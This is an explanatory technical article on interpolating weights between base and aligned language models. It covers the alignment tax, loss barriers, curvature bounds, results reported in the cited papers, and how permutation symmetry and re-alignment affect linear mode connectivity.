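# When linear interpolation between base and aligned model weights breaks down

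## What is interpolated, and what counts as a breakdown

Weight interpolation makes a new neural network by averaging the corresponding parameters of two existing ones. Developers of large language models use it to combine the versions of a model from before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The averaging requires no further training and often restores abilities that the model lost in becoming an assistant, but the result can also score below both original models. Which of these happens depends on the models along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

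### From base model to aligned model

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse requests. Developers add those behaviours in post-training, which usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward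 model with a program that, for example, checks the final answer to a maths problem or runs the tests for a piece of code.

The "base model" here is the checkpoint, or saved set of weights, where post-training starts, and the "aligned model" is the checkpoint where it ends. The base model has often only been pretrained, but in some experiments it has already gone through SFT. This difference affects what averaging the two models' weights can recover.

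Post-training has a cost, which researchers call the alignment tax: abilities that the base model had and the aligned model has lost. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a plain difference of scores on some evaluation,

tax = score(base) − score(aligned),

so a positive number means a loss. The tax is a property of a model and a benchmark together. Google's Gemma-3-12B lost about 2.5 points between its pretrained and its released assistant version on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, while its score on hard competition mathematics rose from 16% to 56%.

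### The line, the chord and the barrier

Write θ for the full list of a model's weights. Interpolation with coefficient λ gives

θ_λ = (1 − λ)·θ_base + λ·θ_aligned.

The interpolated model is the base model at λ = 0, the aligned model at λ = 1, and the plain average of the two at λ = 0.5. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines the task vector as the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before, τ = θ_aligned − θ_base, and adds a multiple of it to the starting model. The result, θ_base + λτ, expands to the formula above, so it describes the same line. In this form λ scales the whole post-training update, which makes it natural to try values above 1, known as extrapolation.

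The interpolated model θ_λ may not work as a language model even when both endpoints do, because averaging the weights of networks is different from averaging their outputs. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b. It returns the input unchanged when a = b = 1, and also when a = b = −1, because the two sign changes cancel. Averaging these two sets of weights gives a = b = 0, and the resulting network returns zero for every input.

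To judge the models on the line one needs to know what to expect of them, and the simplest expectation is that scores also mix in proportion. The straight line between the two endpoints' scores is the chord:

chord(λ) = (1 − λ)·score(base) + λ·score(aligned).

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a checkpoint that lost 24 to 38 points on four tests of extractive question answering (copying the answer out of a given passage) after its developers trained it against a judge's reward. Averaging its weights equally with its parent's recovered 41% of the loss on average across the four tests, less than the 50% that the chord gives at λ = 0.5. Only the English test exceeded 50%, at 66%; the other three recovered 21%, 32% and 46%. The averaged model did not score below both endpoints on any of the tests. Distillation, which requires far more resources because the developers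 must generate new training text, recovered 84%.

Much of the theory uses loss, the model's prediction error on text, instead of benchmark scores. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) defines the error barrier between two networks as the highest error on the line connecting their weights minus the mean of the endpoints' errors. The networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is about zero. *Model Merging* (2026) restates the definition for loss and adds the condition that the endpoints have about the same loss.

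Base and aligned models often fail that condition, since post-training gives up some skill at predicting ordinary text. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, interpolated the transformer blocks of four released pairs (Qwen2.5 at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) and measured the loss on Wikipedia text. The loss fell steadily from the aligned end to the base end, by 0.04 to 0.09 nats, the unit of loss under natural logarithms. There is no bump on those lines, yet the 2019 formula returns half the gap between the endpoints as a "barrier". (The preprint's conclusion still lists this measurement as future work, so its figures call for some caution.) For unequal endpoints it makes more sense to measure from the chord:

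barrier = max over λ of [ loss(θ_λ) − (1 − λ)·loss(θ_base) − λ·loss(θ_aligned) ].

A loss that changes in a straight line from one end to the other then has a barrier of zero, as it should.

### Averaging across the RLHF stage

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) was an early and thorough test. The team fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on ShareGPT conversations, then ran RLHF on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Their main algorithm was rejection sampling, which repeated a cycle in which the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model selected the best answer to each, and the model trained on those answers. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while scores on common-sense question answering rose at first and then fell.

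They then averaged the model from before RLHF with the model from after it, at many values of λ, and plotted reward against benchmark scores. For comparison they tried early stopping, penalties on how far the weights move, low-rank adaptation (which restricts training to a small add-on for each weight matrix), distillation from the earlier model, and a moving average of weights during training. With every method, retaining more of the old abilities meant getting less reward. For a given reward, averaging usually retained more than nearly all the other methods. Replay of pretraining data was a partial exception. It did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data. Averaging also did better than a stronger KL penalty, the usual term in reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting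 point.

The model at λ = 0 had already been through SFT, so averaging can recover only what was lost during RLHF, not what was lost earlier during SFT. The same limit applies to the test on Mistral-7B, which averaged an SFT version of that model with Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained from that SFT version with DPO. Averaging also gave a strong trade-off in that test.

Lin and colleagues also offered a simplified model to explain why averaging helps. In it, two one-layer classifiers each rely on a set of features, any of which may fail. Averaging pools the features, and a more varied pool is less likely to fail all at once. Averaging helps more when the two tasks are similar, unless both classifiers already use the same features. Since the lower layers of a network tend to hold features that many tasks share, averaging should help most there. To test this, Lin and colleagues split OpenLLaMA's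 26 layers into three parts and averaged one part at a time, leaving the other two at their RLHF values. Averaging only the lowest part raised both the reward and the benchmark scores. This fits the prediction, though a language model is much more complex than the classifiers in the simplified model.

Giving each part its own coefficient improved the trade-off a little further. Zephyr-7B-β's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9.

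### From pretrained model to released assistant

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2026) reports the strongest recent results. Hu and colleagues interpolated all the way from pretrained models to the instruction-tuned versions that their developers had released, using models from the Gemma 3 family and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The published version adds Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and a set of safety tests to their 2025 preprint of the same title.

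A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, post-training lowered Gemma-3-12B's accuracy from 42.4% to 39.8% and raised its calibration error from 0.02 to 0.53. Across the seven Gemma and Qwen models tested, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell, but calibration got much worse in every model. The reason seems to be inflated confidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' mean confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% without a matching gain in accuracy.

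Most of the paper's headline figures use spherical interpolation, which moves along an arc between the two weight vectors instead of a straight line. The full tables also give linear merges for Gemma and Qwen, but not for Llama. The next table gives the linear results on MMLU-Pro, with the spherical gain for comparison. The gains are differences between the accuracies that Hu and colleagues published.

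| Model | Base | Aligned | Best linear merge | Gain over aligned, linear | Gain over aligned, spherical | Gain over better endpoint, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 30.7 (λ = 0.4) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 44.2 (λ = 0.4) | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 (λ = 0.5) | 3.8 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7 | 28.1 | 29.3 (λ = 0.8) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
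| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 | 32.8 | 37.7 (λ = 0.9) | 4.9 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 45.8 (λ = 0.7) | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

In every row, some interpolated model is more accurate than both the base and aligned models. For Gemma-3-12B at λ = 0.4, accuracy is 2.8 points above the chord, the straight line between the two endpoint scores. Calibration error at the same point is 0.22, close to the chord's 0.23. So merging restores calibration roughly in proportion to the base model's weight.

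Hu and colleagues conclude that merging works better as models grow. With spherical interpolation, they report gains of more than 4 points over the aligned model at 12 and 27 billion parameters. They also report that the best λ settles near 0.4 to 0.5 and that larger models have smoother curves. The claim that gains grow with size fits Gemma better than models in general. In Qwen2.5, the gain is largest at 3 billion parameters and the best λ is between 0.7 and 0.9. For Llama-3.1-8B, spherical merging at best matches the aligned model on MMLU-Pro. Within Gemma, the claim about λ holds better on MMLU-Pro than on GPQA, where the best linear merge is at 0.2 for the 12B model and 0.7 for the 27B model. We can't separate the effect of size from the effect of post-training, because each family has only three or four sizes, each with its own post-training recipe.

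The best λ depends on the measure. For Gemma-3-12B, the linear merge at λ = 0.4 does best on the exam questions in MMLU-Pro, but it loses more than half of the post-training gain on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a minimum word count. The model scores 19% on IFEval before post-training and 77% after, and the merge scores 41%. A merge at λ = 0.9 would keep nearly all of that gain, with 75% on IFEval, and its MMLU-Pro accuracy of 41.4% would still be above the aligned model's.

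Models can break down past λ = 1 even when interpolation between the endpoints is safe. Hu and colleagues tested this by extrapolating along the straight line, adding more than one full task vector to the pretrained Gemma-3-12B. A small overshoot does little harm, with MMLU-Pro accuracy at 38.4% for λ = 1.1. But accuracy drops to 29.5% at λ = 1.5 and 11.6% at λ = 2, barely above guessing among ten options. From λ = 1.1 to 2, IFEval falls from 75% to 10% and hard mathematics from 55% to under 1%. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports a smaller version of the same problem. Extrapolating beyond the trained checkpoint recovered none of the loss the developers were trying to undo and increased it by another 36% on average.

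### Three shapes of curve

Scores of the interpolated models can deviate from the straight line between the endpoint scores in several ways, and only some of these count as breakdowns. The numbers below are invented. All four rows have the same endpoint scores, so testing only the two released models could not distinguish them.

| Score at λ = | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
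| Chord | 60 | 57.5 | 55 | 52.5 | 50 |
| Interior optimum | 60 | 63 | 64 | 59 | 50 |
| Abrupt switch | 60 | 60 | 59 | 51 | 50 |
| Collapse | 60 | 35 | 12 | 30 | 50 |

An interior optimum is a point strictly between the endpoints that scores higher than both. The curve is not monotonic, but interpolation is most useful in this case. The only real danger is mistaking noise for a peak. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), which describes a very small language model, reports six-task averages for a base model (0.4141), its SFT version (0.4137) and four mixtures. The best mixture, at λ = 0.875, scored 0.4150, a difference the paper calls too small to establish a general benefit. The mixture at λ = 0.75 scored 0.4133, below both endpoints. The line most likely contains neither an optimum nor a collapse, although judging by the sign of the differences alone would suggest both.

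In an abrupt switch, the score stays near one endpoint's value over most of the line and crosses to the other's within a narrow range of λ. Every model along the line still functions, but changing λ doesn't change the behaviour gradually, which matters a great deal for safety behaviours. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic language in which higher scores are safer, Hu and colleagues found that Gemma-3-12B scored 86 when fully aligned and only 58 at λ = 0.9. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 83 to 58 over the same interval and stayed there down to the base model.

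Some of this abruptness may come from how the models were evaluated. Several other measures in the same tables also jump between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1. Llama-3.1-8B's IFEval score rises from 39% (spherical) to 73%, and Qwen2.5-3B loses all of its large gain on MMLU-Pro. A difference in how the evaluation presented prompts to the merged and released models would produce jumps like these. The published tables do not show whether there was such a difference, so the Gemma accuracy curves, which are smooth up to the endpoint, are firmer evidence.

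A collapse is a stretch of the line where the model scores far below both endpoints. The line itself has broken down there, and no λ within that stretch is useful. Continued pretraining, a much heavier intervention than ordinary post-training, can cause a collapse. Wang measured a rise in loss of several nats between Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Coder, a derivative with further pretraining on code, but no such rise on the four released pairs described earlier. Merging several fine-tuned models can also create sign conflicts, in which two task vectors push the same parameter in opposite directions, but these can't occur on a base-to-aligned line because it has only one task vector.

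The linear merges of Qwen2.5-7B, which otherwise succeed, appear to collapse on IFEval at two values of λ. They score 23% at λ = 0.2 and 27% at λ = 0.4, below the base model's 29% and far below the aligned model's 71%, but 43% at λ = 0.3. A fault in the merging or scoring seems more likely than a region of high loss between the endpoints. The models plainly work, since their accuracy on MMLU-Pro is a normal 45% at both points. The spherical merges at the same two values score 35% and 45% on IFEval, although the two methods should give almost identical weights for this pair. Wang found a cosine similarity above 0.999 between the blocks of the two endpoints, and the arc and the straight line between such nearly parallel vectors almost coincide. A drop on a single benchmark is weak evidence of collapse unless a second measure, preferably the loss on ordinary text, worsens at the same λ.

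## How distance and curvature shape the curve between two models

The loss on ordinary text is easier to analyse than a benchmark score because it changes smoothly as the weights move, while a benchmark score jumps whenever an answer switches from right to wrong. The most the loss can deviate from the chord, the straight line joining its values at the two models, depends on the distance between the models and on how sharply the loss curves along the line between them.

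### Curvature along the line

Write Δ for the task vector and f(λ) for the loss of the interpolated model θ_base + λΔ. However many billions of weights the models have, f is an ordinary curve in one variable. Its second derivative is

f''(λ) = ΔᵀH(θ_λ)Δ,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to each pair of weights. Multiplying by Δ on both sides leaves only the curvature in the direction of the task vector. Where f'' is positive, the loss curves upward, like the inside of a bowl. Where it is negative, the loss curves downward, like a hilltop.

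Now subtract the chord to get the deviation

d(λ) = f(λ) − (1 − λ)·f(0) − λ·f(1).

The deviation d of the loss f from the chord is zero at both ends, and d'' = f'' because the chord is straight. Suppose there is a barrier, meaning that d is positive somewhere in between. Then d rises from zero and later returns to it, so its slope decreases somewhere, and f'' is negative there. Therefore, if the loss curves upward along the whole path, no interpolated model has a loss above the chord.

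An exact formula gives the contribution of each stretch of the line:

d(λ) = −∫₀¹ w(λ, s)·f''(s) ds, with w = s(1 − λ) for s ≤ λ and w = λ(1 − s) for s ≥ λ.

The weight w is largest at s = λ and shrinks to zero at both endpoints. The midpoint's deviation therefore depends mostly on the curvature in the middle of the line, and measuring curvature only at the two released models can miss a barrier between them.

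### A ceiling on the deviation

Let ‖Δ‖ be the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights, and suppose that |f''(λ)| never exceeds κ‖Δ‖² for some constant κ. The weights w integrate to λ(1 − λ)/2, so

|d(λ)| ≤ κ‖Δ‖²·λ(1 − λ)/2 ≤ κ‖Δ‖²/8.

The limit on how far the loss can deviate from the chord is highest at λ = 0.5, where it equals κ‖Δ‖²/8. If κ‖Δ‖² = 0.8, the loss can deviate by at most 0.1. Doubling the distance with the same κ quadruples κ‖Δ‖² to 3.2 and raises the limit to 0.4.

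Song and Zheng (2026), in their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give the same ceiling for the plain average of two models, but they assume that both models are near stationary points, where the loss has almost no slope. The derivation above doesn't need this assumption, because subtracting the chord removes any constant slope. This matters because an aligned model usually isn't at a minimum of the loss on ordinary text.

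Elsewhere, the survey measures the barrier from the worse endpoint instead of the chord, which can hide a rise above the chord. If the endpoints have losses of 2.0 and 2.4 and the midpoint has 2.3, the midpoint is 0.1 above the chord, but the barrier measured from the worse endpoint is zero.

The loss may not reach this ceiling. If curvature of the full allowed size is upward, the interpolated models do better than the chord by up to the same amount. Upward and downward stretches can also cancel. Only downward curvature can create a barrier. If f'' never goes below −m, the loss can't rise more than m/8 above the chord, however strong the upward curvature is elsewhere.

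### Direction matters as well as distance

The safest choice of κ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian anywhere on the line, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. A task vector rarely points exactly in that direction. The curvature along it, ΔᵀHΔ/‖Δ‖², is an average of all the eigenvalues, weighted by the share of the vector's squared length in each eigenvalue's direction. If 1% of the squared length lies in a direction with curvature 100 and the rest in directions with curvature 0.1, the average is about 1.1, so a ceiling based on the largest eigenvalue would be about 90 times too high.

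Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, derive the corresponding average for a training update. To avoid computing the Hessian, which takes a lot of compute for a large model, they try steps of different sizes in the direction of the update and find the smallest one that increases the loss. They call 2 divided by that step size the critical sharpness. After the first use, the search needs only five or six evaluations of the loss.

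The step direction can be computed from one loss and tested on another. Kalra and colleagues took the pretrained OLMo-2 7B model and computed updates from mixtures of mathematical data and general web text. Without changing the model, they then measured how large a step could be before it raised the loss on various kinds of text. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, critical sharpness was about ten times as high for web text as for the other evaluation sets, so the loss on web text began to rise at roughly a tenth of the step size at which the other losses did. Adding web text to the mixture lowered this sharpness, and the curves for the different sets crossed at about 70% web text. When the team trained on such mixtures for a billion tokens, the best balance between mathematics and general knowledge came at about 60% web text.

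κ depends on the text used to measure the loss as well as on the two models. Loss along the same line may look flat on mathematics but curve steeply on ordinary prose. Curvature also changes during training. In OLMo-2 7B, critical sharpness fell early in pretraining, then rose through the rest of pretraining and the shorter stage after it. Each of these measurements covers a single update direction at one checkpoint, so they don't give the curvature along a whole base-to-aligned line.

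Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared the effects of moving model weights the same distances in different directions. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, benchmark scores stayed almost constant for some distance in a random direction and then collapsed. In the worst direction an optimiser could find, the models lost their abilities at the smallest step tested.

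Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. For Qwen2.5-7B, the direction towards its developers' further fine-tuned version behaved much like a random one. The direction from one pass of training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, had a narrower safe range. Safety collapsed quickly along the direction from ten training steps on harmful examples, but performance in mathematics, coding and general knowledge did not. Chen and colleagues rescaled all these directions to the same length, so a path can extend past the fine-tuned model. Their curves therefore show more about a model's sensitivity to different directions than about the line between two particular checkpoints.

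### Why part of the update can beat all of it

Upward curvature can also explain why the best model is sometimes between the endpoints. Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Task Vector Descent*, approximate the loss along the task vector by a quadratic:

f(λ) = f(0) + gλ + hλ²/2.

Here g is the slope at the starting model and h is the curvature ΔᵀHΔ, which the approximation treats as constant. The loss is an average over all the kinds of data that the model should handle, while training has followed the loss on only one of them. Training can therefore carry the model past the point where the average loss is lowest. When h is positive, that point is at

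λ* = −g/h,

or at the nearest end of the line if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1.

With g = −1 and h = 1.6, the best λ is 0.625, where the loss is 0.3125 lower than at the start. The full update lowers the loss by only 0.2. A quarter of the update lowers it by the same amount, because the rest first lowers the loss further and then raises it back to that level. At λ = 1.25, the loss returns to its starting value. In this model, the step at which Kalra and colleagues' search would stop is always twice the best step.

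Doubling the length of the task vector without changing its direction doubles the slope term to −2 but quadruples the curvature term to 6.4. The best λ halves to 0.3125, which gives the same model as before, and the full update now raises the loss by 1.2. Under these assumptions, the best coefficient is inversely proportional to the length of the update.

The experiments in *Task Vector Descent* partly agree. The paper trained GPT-2, a small language model, on ten kinds of text in turn and kept a fraction λ of the update after each run on one kind of text. With runs of 512 minibatches, keeping 60% of the update gave an average improvement of 0.463 bits per token, against 0.386 for keeping all of it. With runs of a single minibatch, keeping all of it was best. In another experiment, on books, partial updates helped at the three higher learning rates and hurt at the lowest, as expected if only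 the larger updates overshoot.

But when the team trained a model from random weights, the best fraction rose from 60% for runs of up to 256 minibatches to 80% for runs of 1,024 or more. The inverse relation assumes that longer training lengthens the task vector without changing its direction, and that the landscape has fixed curvature. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a model learning language from scratch. All these experiments also rescaled updates repeatedly during training, so they are indirect evidence about a single interpolation between a base and an aligned model.

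Gemma-3-12B provides a more direct check. A parabola through Hu and colleagues' linear results on MMLU-Pro at λ = 0, 0.4 and 1 can predict their results at other values of λ:

| λ | Accuracy from the parabola | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 41.1% | 41.4% |
| 1.1 | 38.2% | 38.4% |
| 1.5 | 29.6% | 29.5% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 11.6% |

The fit is very close, even well beyond the aligned model, which suggests that the gain at λ = 0.4 and the failure at λ = 2 lie on the same smooth curve. But this is one model on one benchmark, and accuracy doesn't have to follow the same curve as loss.

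Upward curvature also affects whether averaging weights works better than averaging the outputs of two separate models. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, study this for models that generate vehicle trajectories in driving simulations. With squared error as the loss, they find approximately

loss(mixed weights) − loss(mixed outputs) ≈ −λ(1 − λ)/2·f'' + λ(1 − λ)/2·D,

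where D is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. The first term is the drop below the chord that constant curvature produces. The second is the benefit that output averaging gets from the models' disagreement. Averaging weights wins when f'' is larger than D, and it gave the better trade-off in their tests.

Nie and colleagues also prove that the best interpolated model falls short of the true optimum by at most a constant times ‖Δ‖². The proof assumes that the reward is strongly concave around the two models, which is equivalent to a loss that curves upward everywhere. This assumption rules out a barrier. Their endpoints were two models fine-tuned from a common start towards opposing preferences, so the result applies less directly to a base model and its aligned version.

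### Why a collapse needs more than overshoot

A quadratic with positive h curves upward everywhere. Between λ = 0 and λ = 1 it stays on or below the chord, which never rises above the worse endpoint. Overshoot can therefore make the full update worse than a partial one, or even worse than no update, but it can't make an interpolated model worse than both endpoints. A collapse like the one Wang measured between Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Coder therefore requires a loss curve that bends downward somewhere between the endpoints.

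The two-weight network from the previous section has such a shape. Its squared error for an input of 1 is (ab − 1)². On the line between its two solutions, a = b = 1 and a = b = −1, this becomes

f(λ) = 16λ²(1 − λ)².

The error is zero at both ends and 1 in the middle. The curvature f'' is 32 at each end, changes sign at about λ = 0.21 and again at 0.79, and reaches −16 at the midpoint. Each solution sits at the bottom of a bowl, with a hill between the two. Since f'' never goes below −16, the error can rise by at most 16/8 = 2, which is twice the actual height. Large networks have many more equivalent solutions of this kind, including those from permutation symmetry, the freedom to reorder hidden units.

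Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, use the same curve, written as (θ − 1)²(θ + 1)², to illustrate how barriers arise. They also derive an estimate of the barrier from the Hessians H₁ and H₂ at the two ends:

barrier(λ) ≈ λ(1 − λ)/2 · Δᵀ[λH₁ + (1 − λ)H₂]Δ.

In this estimate, upward curvature raises the loss above the chord, although a curve that bends upward along its whole length lies below its chord. The effect is reversed because the estimate assumes that the loss has zero slope at both ends. A loss that is flat and curves upward at each end must rise as the path leaves either model, so it must turn over somewhere in between. For the two-weight network, the estimate at the midpoint is 4, four times the true barrier, because it omits higher-order terms that are large at that distance.

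The estimate did better on real networks. Singh and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers that had split from a shared training run, and the predicted barriers were roughly the right size. The match was closer when they interpolated one layer at a time, and it required using both the distance and the curvature in the estimate. The formula is harder to justify on a line between base and aligned weights, because the zero-slope assumption usually fails for at least one endpoint. It probably failed on the steadily sloping lines that Wang measured.

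### How a small rise in loss can become a large drop in score

A barrier that looks negligible in loss per token can still matter on tasks with long answers. If an answer is correct only when every token is correct, and the model gets each token right independently with probability p, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability pⁿ.

| Length of answer | p = 0.999 | p = 0.997 |
|---|---|---|
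| 10 tokens | 99% | 97% |
| 100 tokens | 90% | 74% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37% | 5% |

If each position has only one acceptable token, the loss per token is −ln p, which is about 0.001 nats in the first column and 0.003 in the second. This rise of 0.002 nats per token removes most of the score on a 1,000-token answer but hardly changes the score on a ten-token one. The ceiling on the rise, κ‖Δ‖²/8, reaches 0.002 when κ‖Δ‖² is 0.016, far below the 0.8 in the earlier example.

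The score can also depart from a straight line between its endpoints when the loss has no barrier. If the loss per token rises linearly from 0.001 to 0.003, the score on 1,000-token answers falls from 37% to 5%. Halfway, it is about 14%, well below the 21% that a straight line would give. The score still always stays between its two endpoint values. In this simplified setting, it can fall below both only if the loss on the correct answers rises above both of its own endpoint values.

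Real answers break these assumptions. Errors aren't independent, because most tokens in a solution are easy and the difficult ones may be few and close together. One mistake can also lead to others, since the model continues from its own faulty text, though it may also correct its own mistakes. Most questions also allow many wordings of a correct answer. Much of the loss on ordinary text therefore reflects a choice among acceptable words, and a change in those preferences needn't be an error. This makes the loss a poor substitute for the error rate in the formula. If it were used that way, even the smallest gap that Wang measured between a base model and its aligned version, 0.04 nats, would reduce the probability of success over 1,000 tokens by a factor of e⁴⁰, yet released assistants regularly produce correct answers of that length.

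Chen and colleagues also found that, as they moved the weights, benchmark scores based on the probability of a given answer changed smoothly, while scores based on answers the model wrote itself stayed flat and then fell suddenly. Within the flat region, the models often reworded their solutions and still reached the correct result, even when they always chose the most probable next token. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the flat region is more than a side effect of scoring answers as right or wrong. The independent-error formula doesn't account for this tolerance, so it exaggerates the damage from small changes. A flat score on written answers can also hide a loss that is already rising, so it gives little warning that a drop may be close.

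## The shared pretrained basin and how a model can leave it

Averaging the weights of two networks can produce a useless network even when both are equally good at a task. How likely this is depends heavily on how much of their training the networks share. Song and Zheng call a shared pretrained starting point the most important factor behind the strong connectivity of fine-tuned language models. The original evidence comes from image classifiers and concerns lines between two descendants of one network, whereas a base-to-aligned line joins a network to its own descendant.

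### When two copies of a network stay connected

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* reports the experiment behind the idea of linear mode connectivity. The team trained a network for k steps, copied it, and finished training both copies on the same data, but with different random data orders and image augmentations. They then measured the error of 30 evenly spaced models on the line between the trained copies' weights. They counted the copies as connected if the highest error was less than 2 percentage points above the mean error of the two endpoints.

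Copies of a network made before any training usually weren't linearly connected, even though they began with identical random weights. Error on the line between their trained weights rose to the level of random guessing in every network except LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For copies made later in training, this rise in error shrank and then disappeared.

| Network | Images | Share of training before copies become connected |
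|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (larger photographs) | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

The result depended on the state of the network when it was copied, not on later copies having less time to drift apart. When the team gave the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run whatever the value of k, restarting the learning rate schedule, the barriers were the same as before. The figures in the table are for test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became connected later, and Inception-v3 didn't become connected at any point the team tried.

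A pretrained language model is far past the early phase of its training, so by analogy models fine-tuned from it should be connected too. But both copies in these experiments kept training on their original task, whereas post-training changes the data and often the objective.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet on chest X-rays and on several collections of photographs, clip art and quick sketches. They found no barrier between two fine-tuned copies, but a clear barrier between two networks trained on the same task from random weights, even when both started from the same random weights.

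The fine-tuned copies also had similar internal features. On the X-rays, Neyshabur and colleagues compared the features in corresponding layers with a similarity measure that equals 1 for a perfect match. Similarity ranged from 0.16 to 0.82 for two fine-tuned copies but stayed below 0.05 for two networks trained from scratch. Averaging the weights at a given position makes more sense when that position has the same function in both networks.

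Neyshabur and colleagues define a basin as a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Their definition also requires that the loss stay close to its average across most of the region and be higher just outside. Convexity matters for interpolation because a weighted average of two models always lies on the straight line between them, and many networks connected by a curved low-loss path have no straight one. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, built curved low-loss paths for an image generator and for a model that matches images with captions, retraining the network after each move.

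Neither the 2019 result nor the 2020 result establishes what happens on a line from parent to child, because two children can share a basin that doesn't include their parent. A ResNet-20 copied after 3% of its training, for example, may have a much higher loss than the children trained from it. For language models, the direct evidence still comes from the interpolations between released pairs by Wang and by Hu and colleagues.

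### How reordering units creates a barrier

The simplest reason for two good networks to have a bad average is that they do the same computation with their units in a different order. Take a network with two hidden units that computes

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x),

where relu(z) is z for positive z and zero otherwise. One unit handles positive inputs and the other negative ones, so the network returns its input unchanged, f(x) = x. Its hidden weights are (1, −1) and its output weights are also (1, −1).

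Swapping the two units changes the hidden weights to (−1, 1) and the output weights to (−1, 1). The function stays the same, because addition doesn't depend on order. But the average of the two networks has all its weights at zero and returns 0 for every input. Elsewhere on the line, each weight is 1 − 2λ times its original value, which gives

f_λ(x) = (1 − 2λ)²·x.

At λ = 0.25 the network returns a quarter of its input. For an input of 1 the squared error is 16λ²(1 − λ)², the same curve as for the two-weight network in the previous section, where flipping signs caused the barrier.

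Swapping the units back before averaging removes the barrier, since the two networks are then identical. In real networks, the right order is hard to find because a layer of ten units already has 3,628,800 possible orders, and the counts for successive layers multiply.

### What re-alignment can now achieve

Re-alignment methods change one network's weights to match the other's more closely without changing the function it computes. Transformers, the architecture of current language models, allow other such changes besides reordering. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) classify them in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. The neurons in each feed-forward layer and the attention heads in each attention layer can change order. The residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, can be rotated if every layer that reads or writes it compensates.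 Inside an attention head, some pairs of matrices affect the result only through their product, so one can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if the other is multiplied by its inverse.

Theus and colleagues' most successful method starts with the reordering and rotation that make the two models' weights most similar. It then adjusts the reordering and rotation by gradient descent to lower the loss of models near the middle of the line. These adjustments change the functions computed by the models along the line but not those computed by the endpoints.

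Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the method by adjusting both endpoints. The search found better linear paths this way, even though any pair of adjustments is in theory equivalent to a single adjustment of one model. The next table gives barriers from the two papers, all for pairs of separately trained models.

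| Models | Test data | Barrier before | Barrier after | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers | CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.00 | Theus and colleagues |
| Small vision transformers | CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 0.00 | Theus and colleagues |
| Six-layer models in the style of GPT-2 | BookCorpus | 4.35 | 0.41 | Theus and colleagues |
| ViT-Large, a vision transformer | ImageNet | 6.47 | 0.66 | Li and Shen |
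| Pythia-160M | WikiText | 6.28 | 0.18 | Li and Shen |
| Pythia-6.9B | WikiText | 3.74 | 0.18 | Li and Shen |
| OLMo-7B | WikiText | 8.10 | 1.53 | Li and Shen |

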